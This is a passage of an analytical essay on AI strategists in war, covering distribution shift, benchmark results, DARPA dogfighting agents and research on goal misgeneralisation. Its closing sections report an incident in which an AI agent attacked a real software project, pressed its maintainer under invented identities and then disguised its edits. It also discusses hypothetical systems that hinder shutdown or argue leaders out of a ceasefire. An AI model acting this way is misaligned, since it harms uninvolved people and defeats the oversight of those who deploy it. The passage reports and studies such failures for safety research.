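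Luttwak thinks winners go too far because success and applause encourage them to continue, and that stopping in time takes "enormous, cold, calculating intellect". This part of his argument favours an AI strategist, which may be less swayed by applause.

The evidence for this is indirect. Patt reports that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones reach about 50% "efficiency", while units that depend on companies for changes struggle to reach 20%. This suggests fast updates help a lot. But he doesn't define efficiency, the units with programmers may be better in other ways, and people, not an AI, made the changes. Retraining KataGo stopped known attacks but not new ones, which is better evidence that an AI can be repaired quickly than that it can anticipate new attacks.

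### What would slow it down

A new plan often needs new equipment. Drapatyi said that F-16s shoot down 40% of the jet drones and that Ukraine is short of air-to-air missiles for them. A better strategist could use those missiles more wisely but couldn't supply more. Suppose the owner spends four of its 12 weeks on analysis and design, and eight on manufacturing and training. An AI that did the analysis and design instantly would raise the share of time the owner is ahead from 33% to 43%. Software fixes can skip manufacturing. A US defence official told The Washington Post that solutions had sometimes reached Ukraine within hours or days, but gave no examples.

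Simulations can hide limits on the supply of new weapons. In Millennium Challenge, Blue fired 67 more of its new missile-defence interceptors than it could have had even if production had run a year ahead of schedule, according to Van Riper's report. An AI strategist trained in such a simulation would learn to rely on interceptors that didn't exist.

Soldiers have to learn new methods as well. Excalibur shells needed time-consuming calculations and programming, and Ukrainian gunners had largely given up on them before American deliveries stopped. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that when troops receive an unreliable new weapon, "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside". Soldiers might also stop following an AI system that changed its tactics every week. This matters less for a force made up mostly of drones.

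The system also needs information about what the enemy is doing. The alarm after ten shells works only if someone observes where they land, and nobody observed many of the later Excalibur rounds. In 2002, the controllers assumed that Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had bombed its network, and they accepted that it used couriers only after a detailed briefing. A patient enemy can also hide a finished counter while the old method keeps working, so there would be no decline to detect until he used the counter.

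Varying methods helps only if they don't share a weakness. Jamming hurt Excalibur shells, JDAMs and HIMARS guided rockets because all three used satellite signals. It would still have hurt a strategist that switched unpredictably among them. Britain's Storm Shadow missile, which has two other ways to navigate, suffered less from jamming, though Russian air defences shot some down.

An enemy with comparable AI may be the hardest limit to overcome. If the enemy's system finds counters as quickly as the owner's finds answers, both sides adapt faster, but the ratio between their times may hardly change. The advantage would then go to the side with faster factories, better-trained troops or a clearer view of the other. AI is most likely to help its owner out-adapt an enemy who has nothing similar, in contests where a new order or a software patch can answer a counter and the results show quickly.

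A government can measure part of this before a war. In an exercise, the opposing team can introduce a counter that the AI strategist's owners don't know about, and the government can time how long real units take to field an answer. This gives an estimate of Tu that includes the time needed for supply and training, but not an estimate of Tc, which depends on what the enemy has already prepared.

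## How new theatres and new weapons degrade a competent system

An AI strategist can become less effective even if no enemy has studied it. In the invented case, the islands would produce different sensor readings, the people there might fight longer before surrendering, and the untried weapons might change which plans work.

### Three ways conditions can change

The inputs change when a system observes things it rarely or never observed in training. A system that learned to find vehicles in open desert may have to find them under jungle canopy, or in radar images instead of video. The right response to an enemy column might be the same as before, but the system may not detect the column.

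*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small example of a system struggling in new conditions. Researchers trained a policy in simulation to steer an interceptor aircraft into a target. The policy received flight data 40 to 50 times a second in training, but only 10 to 20 times a second in early flight tests. The first flights went badly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the controller or the target-detection system was at fault. When they had the aircraft chase a virtual target instead, the controller worked. The aircraft still met a situation that training had left out, because simulated engagements stopped at interception. In real flight it continued through the virtual target and sometimes turned violently to find it again.

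Base rates change when familiar situations become more or less common. Suppose an AI strategist predicts whether a surrounded garrison is about to surrender. It flags 90% of the garrisons that will surrender and, by mistake, 10% of those that will fight on. In the desert half of all surrounded garrisons surrendered, so 90% of its flags were right. If only 5% surrender among the islands, the share of flags that are right becomes:

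(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

The system assesses each garrison as accurately as before, but a commander who moves his troops on after every flag would be wrong two times in three.

Consequences change when the same action in the same situation leads to a different result. Massed tanks may break through infantry who have only rifles and machine guns but lose badly to infantry with guided missiles, even though the two infantry forces can look much alike from the air.

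### Why changed consequences are the hardest to notice

Staff can use the sensor-data comparison behind the domain-adaptation bound to detect changed inputs before the fighting starts. Changed base rates often show up in the system's output. In the surrender example, the system flagged half the garrisons in the desert and would flag only 14% in the islands, a drop the staff could see before anyone knew which garrisons had surrendered.

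Neither check helps when the same actions start to produce different results. The tanks, the ground and the enemy's positions look the same as before and appear just as often, and the system still estimates its chances from the old link between action and result. Only results can reveal the change, and they arrive after the system has committed its forces.

Suppose massed attacks used to succeed 80% of the time and now succeed 30% of the time. One defeat is weak evidence of the change, because one attack in five failed before. Three defeats in a row would have happened less than 1% of the time at the old rate, so they should prompt the strategist to suspect a change, but by then the army has lost three attacking forces. Even at the new rate, the first three attacks would all fail only about a third of the time, so an occasional success could hide the change for longer.

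The system also gets results only for the plans it chooses. If dispersed attacks now work well, it has no evidence of this until it tries one.

### Language models in different kinds of battle

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 battle scenarios taken from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Each model played a tactical commander and wrote a plan. Three judge models then scored the plan for its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

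Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.94 in desert and other open country, 0.87 in mixed and coastal terrain (the category closest to the invented islands), 0.81 in mountains and forest, and 0.80 in cities. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, fell further, from 0.85 in open country to 0.64 in cities.

These averages compare different battles, and only 18 of the 136 took place in open country. All the models also scored lower on insurgencies than on wars between states, so part of the apparent effect of terrain may come from the kind of war. Li and colleagues suspect that insurgencies are closer to out of distribution because the models' training data contain far more about conventional wars between states, but they didn't measure this.

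The tests of bad information isolate its effect better because the battles stay the same. Some tests removed information by deleting a share of the sentences in each scenario. Others introduced contradictions by replacing tactical details with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible.

| What Claude Opus 4.6 was given | Decision quality |
|---|---|
| The complete scenario | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 |
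| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 |

At the same 40% level, contradictions lowered the model's score by 0.36 points and gaps by 0.10. Once more than 40% of the information was missing, models generally didn't become more cautious or ask for clarification. When details about terrain and civilians were removed but troop numbers remained, models often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the rest.

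The scoring has limits. All three judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among the models tested. The detailed comparison between the judges and human experts covers legal rulings in only 27 scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how well the judges score tactics. Nobody fought the plans out, so a high score shows that a plan satisfied a checklist but not that it would have won.

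The tests also had no human comparison. A general who lost 60% of his military intelligence would plan worse too, so the fall from 0.84 to 0.52 reflects both the harder problem and any mistakes the model made. The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2026, and current models would probably score higher, though it's hard to guess by how much.

### What a high average can hide

A system with an excellent average can still fail on problems that differ only slightly from ones it solves. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as the names or layout. To solve a group reliably, a model had to answer each of the four questions correctly on all four tries.

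The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they reliably solved 85.8% of the groups.

Some drop is inevitable. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The models beat that figure because their errors clustered on particular questions. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right and 97.5% of questions right on all four tries, so it nearly always got a question right every time or wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

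If an AI strategist makes errors like GPT-6.2 Astra's, its owners would learn more by rerunning the wargame with the landing beach moved or the reinforcements delayed by a day than by rerunning it unchanged.

The exam tests reliability on easy tasks and has nothing to do with war. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the results matter more for a system that interprets aerial photographs than for one that works from written reports.

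### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters. The agent built by Heron Systems beat seven other companies' agents and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, who was careful to say that the AI had won "in this limited environment".

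The trial had considerable limits. The agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in a real theatre, according to Aviation Today (2020). The two sides fought only with guns, and the agent could ignore training rules that had shaped the pilot's habits, such as keeping at least 500 feet from the other aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Javorsek himself warned that simulation "is doomed to succeed" (The Next Web, 2020).

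DARPA then put AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, and they first flew it in December 2022. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the new programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming as close as 2,000 feet, and the safety pilots never had to take over.

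Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that, according to Hefron, the programme's simulations had no rule against breaking the airframe by overloading it, so the team added one before the live dogfights. An agent trained without such a rule could win every simulated fight partly by making turns that would break a real aircraft, though the Heron agent of 2020 reportedly stayed within the F-16's limits. The 100,000 lines are only a rough guide to how much the simulations had missed, since nobody has published how many of them corrected errors and how many added features. The results of the live dogfights are classified, so outsiders can't compare them with the 5–0.

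The agents kept receiving unrealistic information for longer. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, the Air Force test pilot Gregory Search (2025) explains that the X-62A's agent did not have to find its opponent with sensors, because the opponent's aircraft sent it the data. The data consisted of fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second, with false alarms and dropouts.

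In April 2026, more than five years after the simulated contest, an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept an airborne target (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet over eight flights. Neither account mentions jamming or any attempt by the T-38 to escape.

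Progress has since been quick. In July an AI agent flew another modified F-16 in a programme that, according to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements*, tackles "previously avoided" problems such as fully integrated sensors and changing conditions. By September, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and combat at longer distances was the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that in November uncrewed combat aircraft flew in formation and carried out air-combat tactics beyond visual range for the first time.

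The skill survived the move to real aircraft, but only after engineers found the differences and worked on them in peacetime, with a pilot ready to take the controls. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the X-62A's team can fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours. A government that sends an AI strategist straight from desert wargames to an island war would have to find the differences between the two during combat.

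### General-purpose models and unfamiliar problems

The dogfighting agents learned one task, but an AI strategist built on a general-purpose model of 2026 would start with far broader knowledge. Such models have also solved problems that nobody had solved before. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation, in the proof checker Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with deep consequences for prime numbers. These results didn't exist when the models were trained, so the models can't have copied them from their training data. Novelty alone therefore doesn't make these models fail, as it did many narrow systems.

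A general-purpose model can use a written description of a new weapon. If its owner tells it that enemy infantry now carry missiles that can destroy a tank from three kilometres away, it can work out that tanks attacking without infantry or artillery are in danger, even if it has never seen an example of such an attack. The 2020 dogfighting agent took in only numbers about two aircraft, so it could not have used a description of a new missile.

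Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because the rules of logic stay the same from one theorem to the next. A proof checker also catches mistakes at once, so a model can fail thousands of times with little harm. In war, the link between plans and results may itself have changed, and people die with each attempt. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what they have seen, but much weaker evidence that a model would notice a changed consequence without being told.

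Models sometimes miss a change even when it is stated outright. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been altered. These errors made up less than 1% of all attempts, so the best models usually notice the changed detail, but such a detail may be less clear in a report from the front.

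### Human commanders in new conditions

A leader deciding whether to rely on an AI strategist has to compare it with the people who would otherwise decide, who also do worse in new conditions. In 1967, Israeli tanks broke through Egypt's army in the Sinai within days. Israel's army concluded that tanks could attack largely alone, and gave less weight to infantry and artillery. In October 1973, Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with large numbers of Soviet-made Sagger guided missiles and rocket-propelled grenades. Israeli tanks charged them with little support and suffered heavy losses in the first days, most famously in the failed counter-attack of 8 October.

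Egypt made this change deliberately, choosing those weapons for use against Israeli tanks. But the Israeli commanders made the mistake people tend to make when the same actions start to have different consequences, and repeated a plan that had stopped working. Israeli intelligence knew that Egypt had the missile, but the army misjudged how so many of them would affect its own way of fighting.

The Israelis also recovered quickly. A Sagger's operator had to steer the missile all the way to the target, so tank crews learned to watch for the launch, fire at the operator and keep moving. Commanders also brought up artillery and infantry. About ten days after the war began, Israeli forces crossed the canal themselves. An AI strategist that made the same first mistake would need to recover about as quickly to do no worse than the Israelis did.

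People are not especially reliable on easy tasks either. In *Humanity's First Exam*, individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, while the best models scored 96% to 98% across all the versions. Even the human score is inflated, because the researchers had removed every question that more than one of four people got wrong.

The system can therefore lose much of its advantage and still be the better choice. Suppose that it wins 80% of the time if the old methods still work and 40% if they don't. A human staff wins 60% and 50%, because it is weaker overall but notices the change sooner. If q is the chance that the old methods have stopped working, the system does better when:

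0.8 − 0.4q > 0.6 − 0.1q, or q < 2/3

With these invented numbers, a leader should prefer the system unless the old methods have probably stopped working, even though its win rate would halve if they had. A government could replace the invented numbers with measured ones by testing the system and several human staffs on the same unfamiliar wargames, some of which secretly change what a weapon can do. Without the human results, the government couldn't tell from a fall in the system's win rate whether to rely on the system or the human staffs.

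Win rates leave out the size of a defeat. A system that can order ten attacks in the time a human staff needs to order one could lose all ten before the first results come in.

### Whether a system can tell that it is out of its depth

The leader's choice would be easier if the system warned when its methods stopped working, most simply by lowering its stated confidence. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so when it gives plans an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them succeed. But a system that was calibrated in the old conditions may not be calibrated in the new ones. In the tank example, a system that was perfectly calibrated in the desert would keep giving an 80% chance to attacks that now succeed 30% of the time.

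Current language models often make mistakes without expressing any doubt. Kelly and colleagues had a model check wrong answers for signs of hedging. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second model labelled the same answers and found lower rates, in the same order. Hedging would be a useful warning only if models hedged more often when they were wrong, and these figures can't show that because the researchers didn't label correct answers.

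A second model's opinion may help less than expected. In one group of spatial questions in the exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. If models from several companies endorse a plan, they may all be making the same mistake.

In novelty detection, a separate program compares what the system now observes with its training data and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. This can catch changed inputs, but in a new theatre almost everything differs from the training data, so the alarm might sound constantly and officers would learn to ignore it. To be useful, the program has to separate harmless differences, such as the colour of the ground, from those that change what the system should do. It would probably not raise an alarm about massed tanks facing a new missile, because the scene could look just like those in the training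 data.

A program that forecasts results has a better chance of catching that change. In *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, Li and Castor studied models that predict the outcome of simulated two-against-two air battles flown by DARPA's AI agents. If previously accurate forecasts begin to miss in one kind of engagement, someone may be using a new tactic there, or a weapon may have changed what works. A simulator can supply thousands of results to check against the forecasts, but in a real war the results come slowly, and at first each one could be put down to luck.

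Fixed limits can reduce the damage while results come in. Kohler reports that alongside the infrared tests in April 2026, the Air Force tried out rules that stop an AI agent from exceeding its operators' limits. An army could similarly forbid its AI strategist from committing more than one brigade to any method that has not yet worked in the new theatre. The first attack would then test the method while risking at most one brigade. If the army can obtain the new missile or build a close copy, it can learn some of the same things before the war, without risking a brigade, by firing it at old tanks on a range and giving the system the results.

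## Losing competence and keeping it in pursuit of the wrong goal

Firing the new missile at old tanks would teach an AI strategist to fight better in the new theatre. That improvement helps its owner only if the system still pursues the owner's intended aim.

Engineers call a system robust if it keeps working in conditions it didn't meet in training. They usually measure this on one scale, by comparing the system's scores in new and old conditions. A low score can come from lost competence or from goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and a single scale doesn't distinguish them. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes two scales, one for how well a system's capabilities carry over and one for how well its objective does.

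Mikulik puts the robustness of a system's competence and the robustness of its goal on separate scales. More robust competence is then good only if the goal is robust too, whereas on a single scale more robustness would always be better. Mikulik suggests that people might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation rather than skilfully pursue the wrong objective. Mikulik admits that neither scale has an obvious measure, and some readers of the post doubted that the two can be cleanly separated, but an example shows why the distinction matters.

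### A war in which destruction and settlement part

Suppose an AI strategist's owner wants wars to end in an acceptable settlement and rewards the system in training whenever a campaign ends in one. Suppose also that destroying the enemy's forces brought a settlement in every training campaign, because an enemy without an army had nothing left to bargain with. A system that had learned to pursue destruction as a proxy goal would have made the same decisions and earned the same rewards as one that had learned to pursue settlements.

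The next war is against a nuclear-armed state. Its leaders might accept terms after losing part of their army. If they expect to lose all of it and their hold on power, they may use nuclear weapons first. The figures below are invented.

| Share of the enemy's army destroyed | Chance of a settlement in the training campaigns | Chance of a settlement in the new war | Chance of nuclear use in the new war |
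|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 40% | 45% | 45% | 3% |
| 60% | 70% | 30% | 15% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% | 60% |

A strategist that works as intended destroys about 40% of the army and then recommends offering terms.

A strategist that has lost competence still aims at a settlement. It misjudges which units the enemy's leaders care about, wastes munitions on decoys and overlooks a hint that the enemy is ready to talk. It destroys only 20% of the army, and the war probably drags on. Soldiers die as a result, but the officers working with the system can see the missed targets and the stalled advance.

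A strategist that pursues the proxy goal destroys 40% of the enemy's army and recommends going on. When the enemy asks for a ceasefire, it advises against one because that would protect the remaining 60%. The more competent the strategist is, the more damage it does. A mediocre version destroys 60% of the army with a 15% chance of nuclear use, while an excellent version destroys 90% with a 60% chance of nuclear use.

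Up to the 40% mark, extra skill helps the system pursue whichever goal it has. The new war also looks just like the training campaigns until then, so the system's first weeks would add to its good record.

Skill can also make such a system harder to stop. Mikulik gives the example of a capable agent that hinders human attempts to shut it down, if its abilities extend to that situation. An AI strategist that drafts the options for the head of government could have a similar effect just by ranking a pause last and supporting the ranking with accurate facts about how quickly the enemy would regroup. The system could do this without deliberately concealing its aims, and deliberate concealment is a separate hypothesis.

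Incompetence near nuclear weapons is dangerous too. A confused system might mistake a nuclear command post for an ordinary headquarters, strike it, and cause the escalation that a settlement was meant to avoid. Or it might destroy 90% of the army because it wrongly expected this to make the enemy settle. Only its response to correction would then distinguish it from a system with the wrong goal. So in any one war, an incompetent system could do more harm than one with the wrong goal. But a commenter on Mikulik's post predicts that failures of capability will probably fade as models get larger, while failures of alignment get worse.

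In real wars under human command, destroying an army has not always led to a settlement. In September 1950, American-led forces landed at Inchon and broke the North Korean army within weeks. They then advanced towards the Chinese border, expecting China to stay out. China entered the war in strength, and the fighting lasted until July 1953, when an armistice left the front line close to the prewar border between North and South Korea.

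### When training can't separate two goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the distinction between losing competence and keeping it in pursuit of the wrong goal in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but they define the failure for trained agents in general.

U is the objective that training rewards, which in the example is a settlement, and Ũ is some other objective, such as destruction. Each σ is a set of conditions, such as desert wars against enemies without nuclear weapons, and S is the collection of all such sets available for training. An agent supplies a policy for each σ. It is robustly capable on S with respect to U if, in every σ in S, no other policy would earn more U on average than the agent's.

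Training has what Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if:

best policies for U in σ = best policies for Ũ in σ, for every σ in S

The training campaigns in the example are ambiguous in this sense because whatever destroyed the most forces also gave the best chance of a settlement.

An agent goal-misgeneralises in new conditions if it meets two requirements:

1. In the training conditions, it is robustly capable with respect to U.
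2. In the new conditions, it is robustly capable with respect to some other objective Ũ, and its policies do very badly by U.

The first requirement excludes a system that was never competent, and the second excludes one that has lost its competence. If 90% is the most that anyone could destroy, the strategist that excels at destruction meets both. Its chance of a settlement is 10%, when a better policy would have had a 45% chance. The bungling strategist fails the second requirement because it achieves neither much destruction nor a good chance of a settlement.

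Lemma 1 of the paper gives two assumptions under which training may produce an agent that goal-misgeneralises. The first is that training may produce any agent that is robustly capable in the training conditions. The second is that training is ambiguous between U and another objective, Ũ, that differs badly from U in some other conditions.

In training, an agent that always does what is best for Ũ also does what is best for U, so it is robustly capable there and training may produce it. Under conditions where U and Ũ differ, the agent still does what is best for Ũ and so performs very badly on U.

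### What "may" leaves open

The lemma gives no probability for this outcome. Under the same assumptions, training may instead produce an agent that pursues settlements everywhere, since that agent is also robustly capable in the training conditions. The lemma does imply that perfect training results can't show which agent training produced, because a government would see the same winning campaigns from either one.

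How worrying this is depends heavily on the assumption that training is indifferent between equally capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. Training that continues until the agent reaches some level of skill is not indifferent between a skilled agent and an unskilled one, but it can still be indifferent between two equally skilled agents with different goals.

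Real training probably favours some goals over others. A system that gains and loses reward over a long campaign gets only one settlement, at the end, but can observe destroyed tanks every day, so destruction may be easier to learn. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about why states fight and how wars end, which may make settlement easier to learn. Either tendency could be strong, so the outcome that the lemma permits might be almost certain or very rare, depending on which tendency prevails. Developers who knew which goal their training favoured would no longer have to assume that it favoured neither, but they would need evidence other than the system's wins.

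The definitions also require the best possible policies, and the two objectives must have exactly the same best policies in every training condition. Suppose the developers add a few campaigns against nuclear-armed states, so that destruction and settlement call for different choices in one campaign out of 100. Training then distinguishes the two objectives, and an agent that is optimal in training must handle those campaigns correctly. But a real system is only roughly optimal. One that pursues destruction would still make the right choices in the other 99 campaigns, so the rewards would count against its goal only 1% of the time. Experiments would have to determine whether that is enough to correct the goal.

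Lemma 1 assumes that the developers rewarded the right thing. If they didn't, the result is worse. Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator whose mistakes in checking an agent's answers follow a pattern the agent can learn. They prove that, under some technical conditions, every robustly capable agent then learns to give the answers the evaluator would accept, even when they are false. This theorem is stronger than the lemma, which says only what may happen. It concerns agents that answer questions, so it applies to war only by analogy. But wargame umpires could easily make such a mistake, for example by crediting the system with a settlement whenever the enemy has no army left, even if the enemy has nuclear weapons. A system trained on their scores would pursue destruction because they rewarded it. The remedy would be to correct the scoring.

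### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralisation used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past pits and monsters to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the pits and monsters, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

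These agents kept the skills they had learned and used them to reach the right-hand end, where the coin no longer was. An agent that had lost competence would have fallen into a pit. In training, "collect the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had required the same moves, as destruction and settlement did in the example.

Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, and the agents then missed it much less often. This is encouraging for an AI strategist's developers, because it suggests that even a few training campaigns in which the intended goal and the wrong goal call for different actions may help a lot. But the developers would have to think of the right campaigns, which may be difficult if they don't already suspect what the wrong goal is, as someone who thinks to move the coin may already suspect that the agent is just running to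 the right.

### What agents pursue when nothing is familiar

CoinRun had one obvious wrong goal that agents could learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies what agents pursue when they have to choose between objects they were never trained to choose between.

Brown and Young trained agents to find an object in small mazes, with a new maze every time. The object had a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and the agent saw the maze as an image. The agent earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The researchers first trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them further on a second object, adding 96 agents for a total of 108.

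For the test, the researchers put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen before. Training had not rewarded a consistent choice between two such objects, so the agents could have wandered or chosen haphazardly.

Mostly they didn't. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

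chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two objects have equal scores, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing either one, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring object to about 73%. The scores were fitted on three-quarters of the pairs and used to predict the rest. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, they correctly identified the object that the agent chose more often. No set of scores could have described an agent's preferences if they had been circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A), as results in Go can be.

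Coherent choices are weaker evidence of a goal than they may seem. An agent might give crosses a high score only because its network responds strongly to their shape, without having anything we would ordinarily call a goal. This makes little practical difference to the owner of an AI strategist, because a system that reliably pursues the wrong thing does the same damage whatever the explanation.

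### Goals that survive later training

An agent can keep pursuing an earlier goal after its developers train it on a new one. Brown and Young found that features of the first object kept their value after training on the second, even when the second object didn't share them. A feature that both objects shared gained extra value, and the second object's new feature then gained less than it would have if the objects had shared nothing.

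They explain this with a model in which training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a ceiling. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn and the ceiling is 4. Training on a blue cross raises the object's value from 0 to 4, divided equally between "blue" and "cross". The developers then switch to a red cross. Its value starts at 2 because the agent already values crosses, so training adds only 2 more, divided equally between "red" and "cross".

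| Feature | Value after training on a blue cross | Value after further training on a red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 3 |
| Red | 0 | 1 |

The agent now values blue more than red, although the last object it was trained to find was red. Suppose it has to choose between a blue ring and a red ring, and rings are worth nothing to it. Blue scores one point higher than red in the model, so the agent would pick the blue ring about 73% of the time.

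In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so in these mazes the order mattered less than which objects the agent had trained on.

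The same arithmetic suggests how an AI strategist might acquire the wrong goal despite later training on the right one. Suppose its developers first train it on single battles and reward it for destroying enemy forces, until destruction alone reaches the ceiling of 4. They then train it on whole campaigns and reward settlements, but every settlement requires destroying the enemy's forces. Because the system already earns the full reward, "settlement" gains no value in the simplified model. The developers would see the system win its campaigns and think the second stage had worked.

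### From mazes to large models

This is an analogy, and Brown and Young deliberately chose a toy setting. They used one kind of network, with 4.8 million adjustable numbers, and one training method. They trained each agent only once, in at most two stages. Some of their findings clearly come from the setting. For instance, shape influenced the agents more than colour did, which is typical of that kind of image-processing network and is not evidence of how a language model evaluates a ceasefire.

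A maze agent also can't be told what its developers want, so it has only the rewards to go on. An AI strategist built on a large language model can read an order stating that the aim is a settlement, and it already has a vast amount of information about nuclear deterrence. Its training would probably cover so many kinds of task that few proxy goals could match the intended one in all of them. A modern model therefore seems much less likely than a CoinRun agent to confuse two goals that its owner can describe.

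Other features of the maze experiments may carry over better. Developers train large models in several stages, some of them meant to shape the model's values. If later stages add to earlier values without replacing them, a final round of training on the laws of war or on a particular commander's intent may govern less of the model's behavior than its results suggest. Brown and Young hope to extend their method to such models but have not yet done so.

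Unlike the agents in the mazes, a large model may be able to state the right goal while its actions serve another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across something like this in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber-misuse filters to see the most the models could do. They ran the challenge 122 times. In ten runs, an agent took action on the real internet against people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

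In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity so that it looked harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

Nobody had asked the agent to do any of this. According to AISI, it did so to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task harder than the testers intended by leading the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But it also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The testers had not explicitly told it to leave outsiders alone.

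Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 exceeded the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The system was clearly still competent. It kept up a plan over many steps, adapted when it met resistance, and failed because a person was careful. It is harder to say what goal it was pursuing.

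### A mistaken belief or a wrong goal

During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it had simply been mistaken, the incident would be closer to a failure of competence, in which a system with acceptable aims misreads its surroundings.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a fully simulated environment. In separate conversations, they asked it about the same situation.

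With about four pieces of evidence of harm added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with 16 added, it still attacked in every sample. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 samples.

The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason the investigators found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue. Ordinary confusion should also produce some errors in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the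 motive was probably to complete the assigned task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

On that reading, the incident resembles goal misgeneralisation, with completing the task as a proxy for the intended goal of completing it without harming outsiders. The two goals presumably coincided in most of the model's training, since training exercises seldom involve real outsiders whom the model could deceive.

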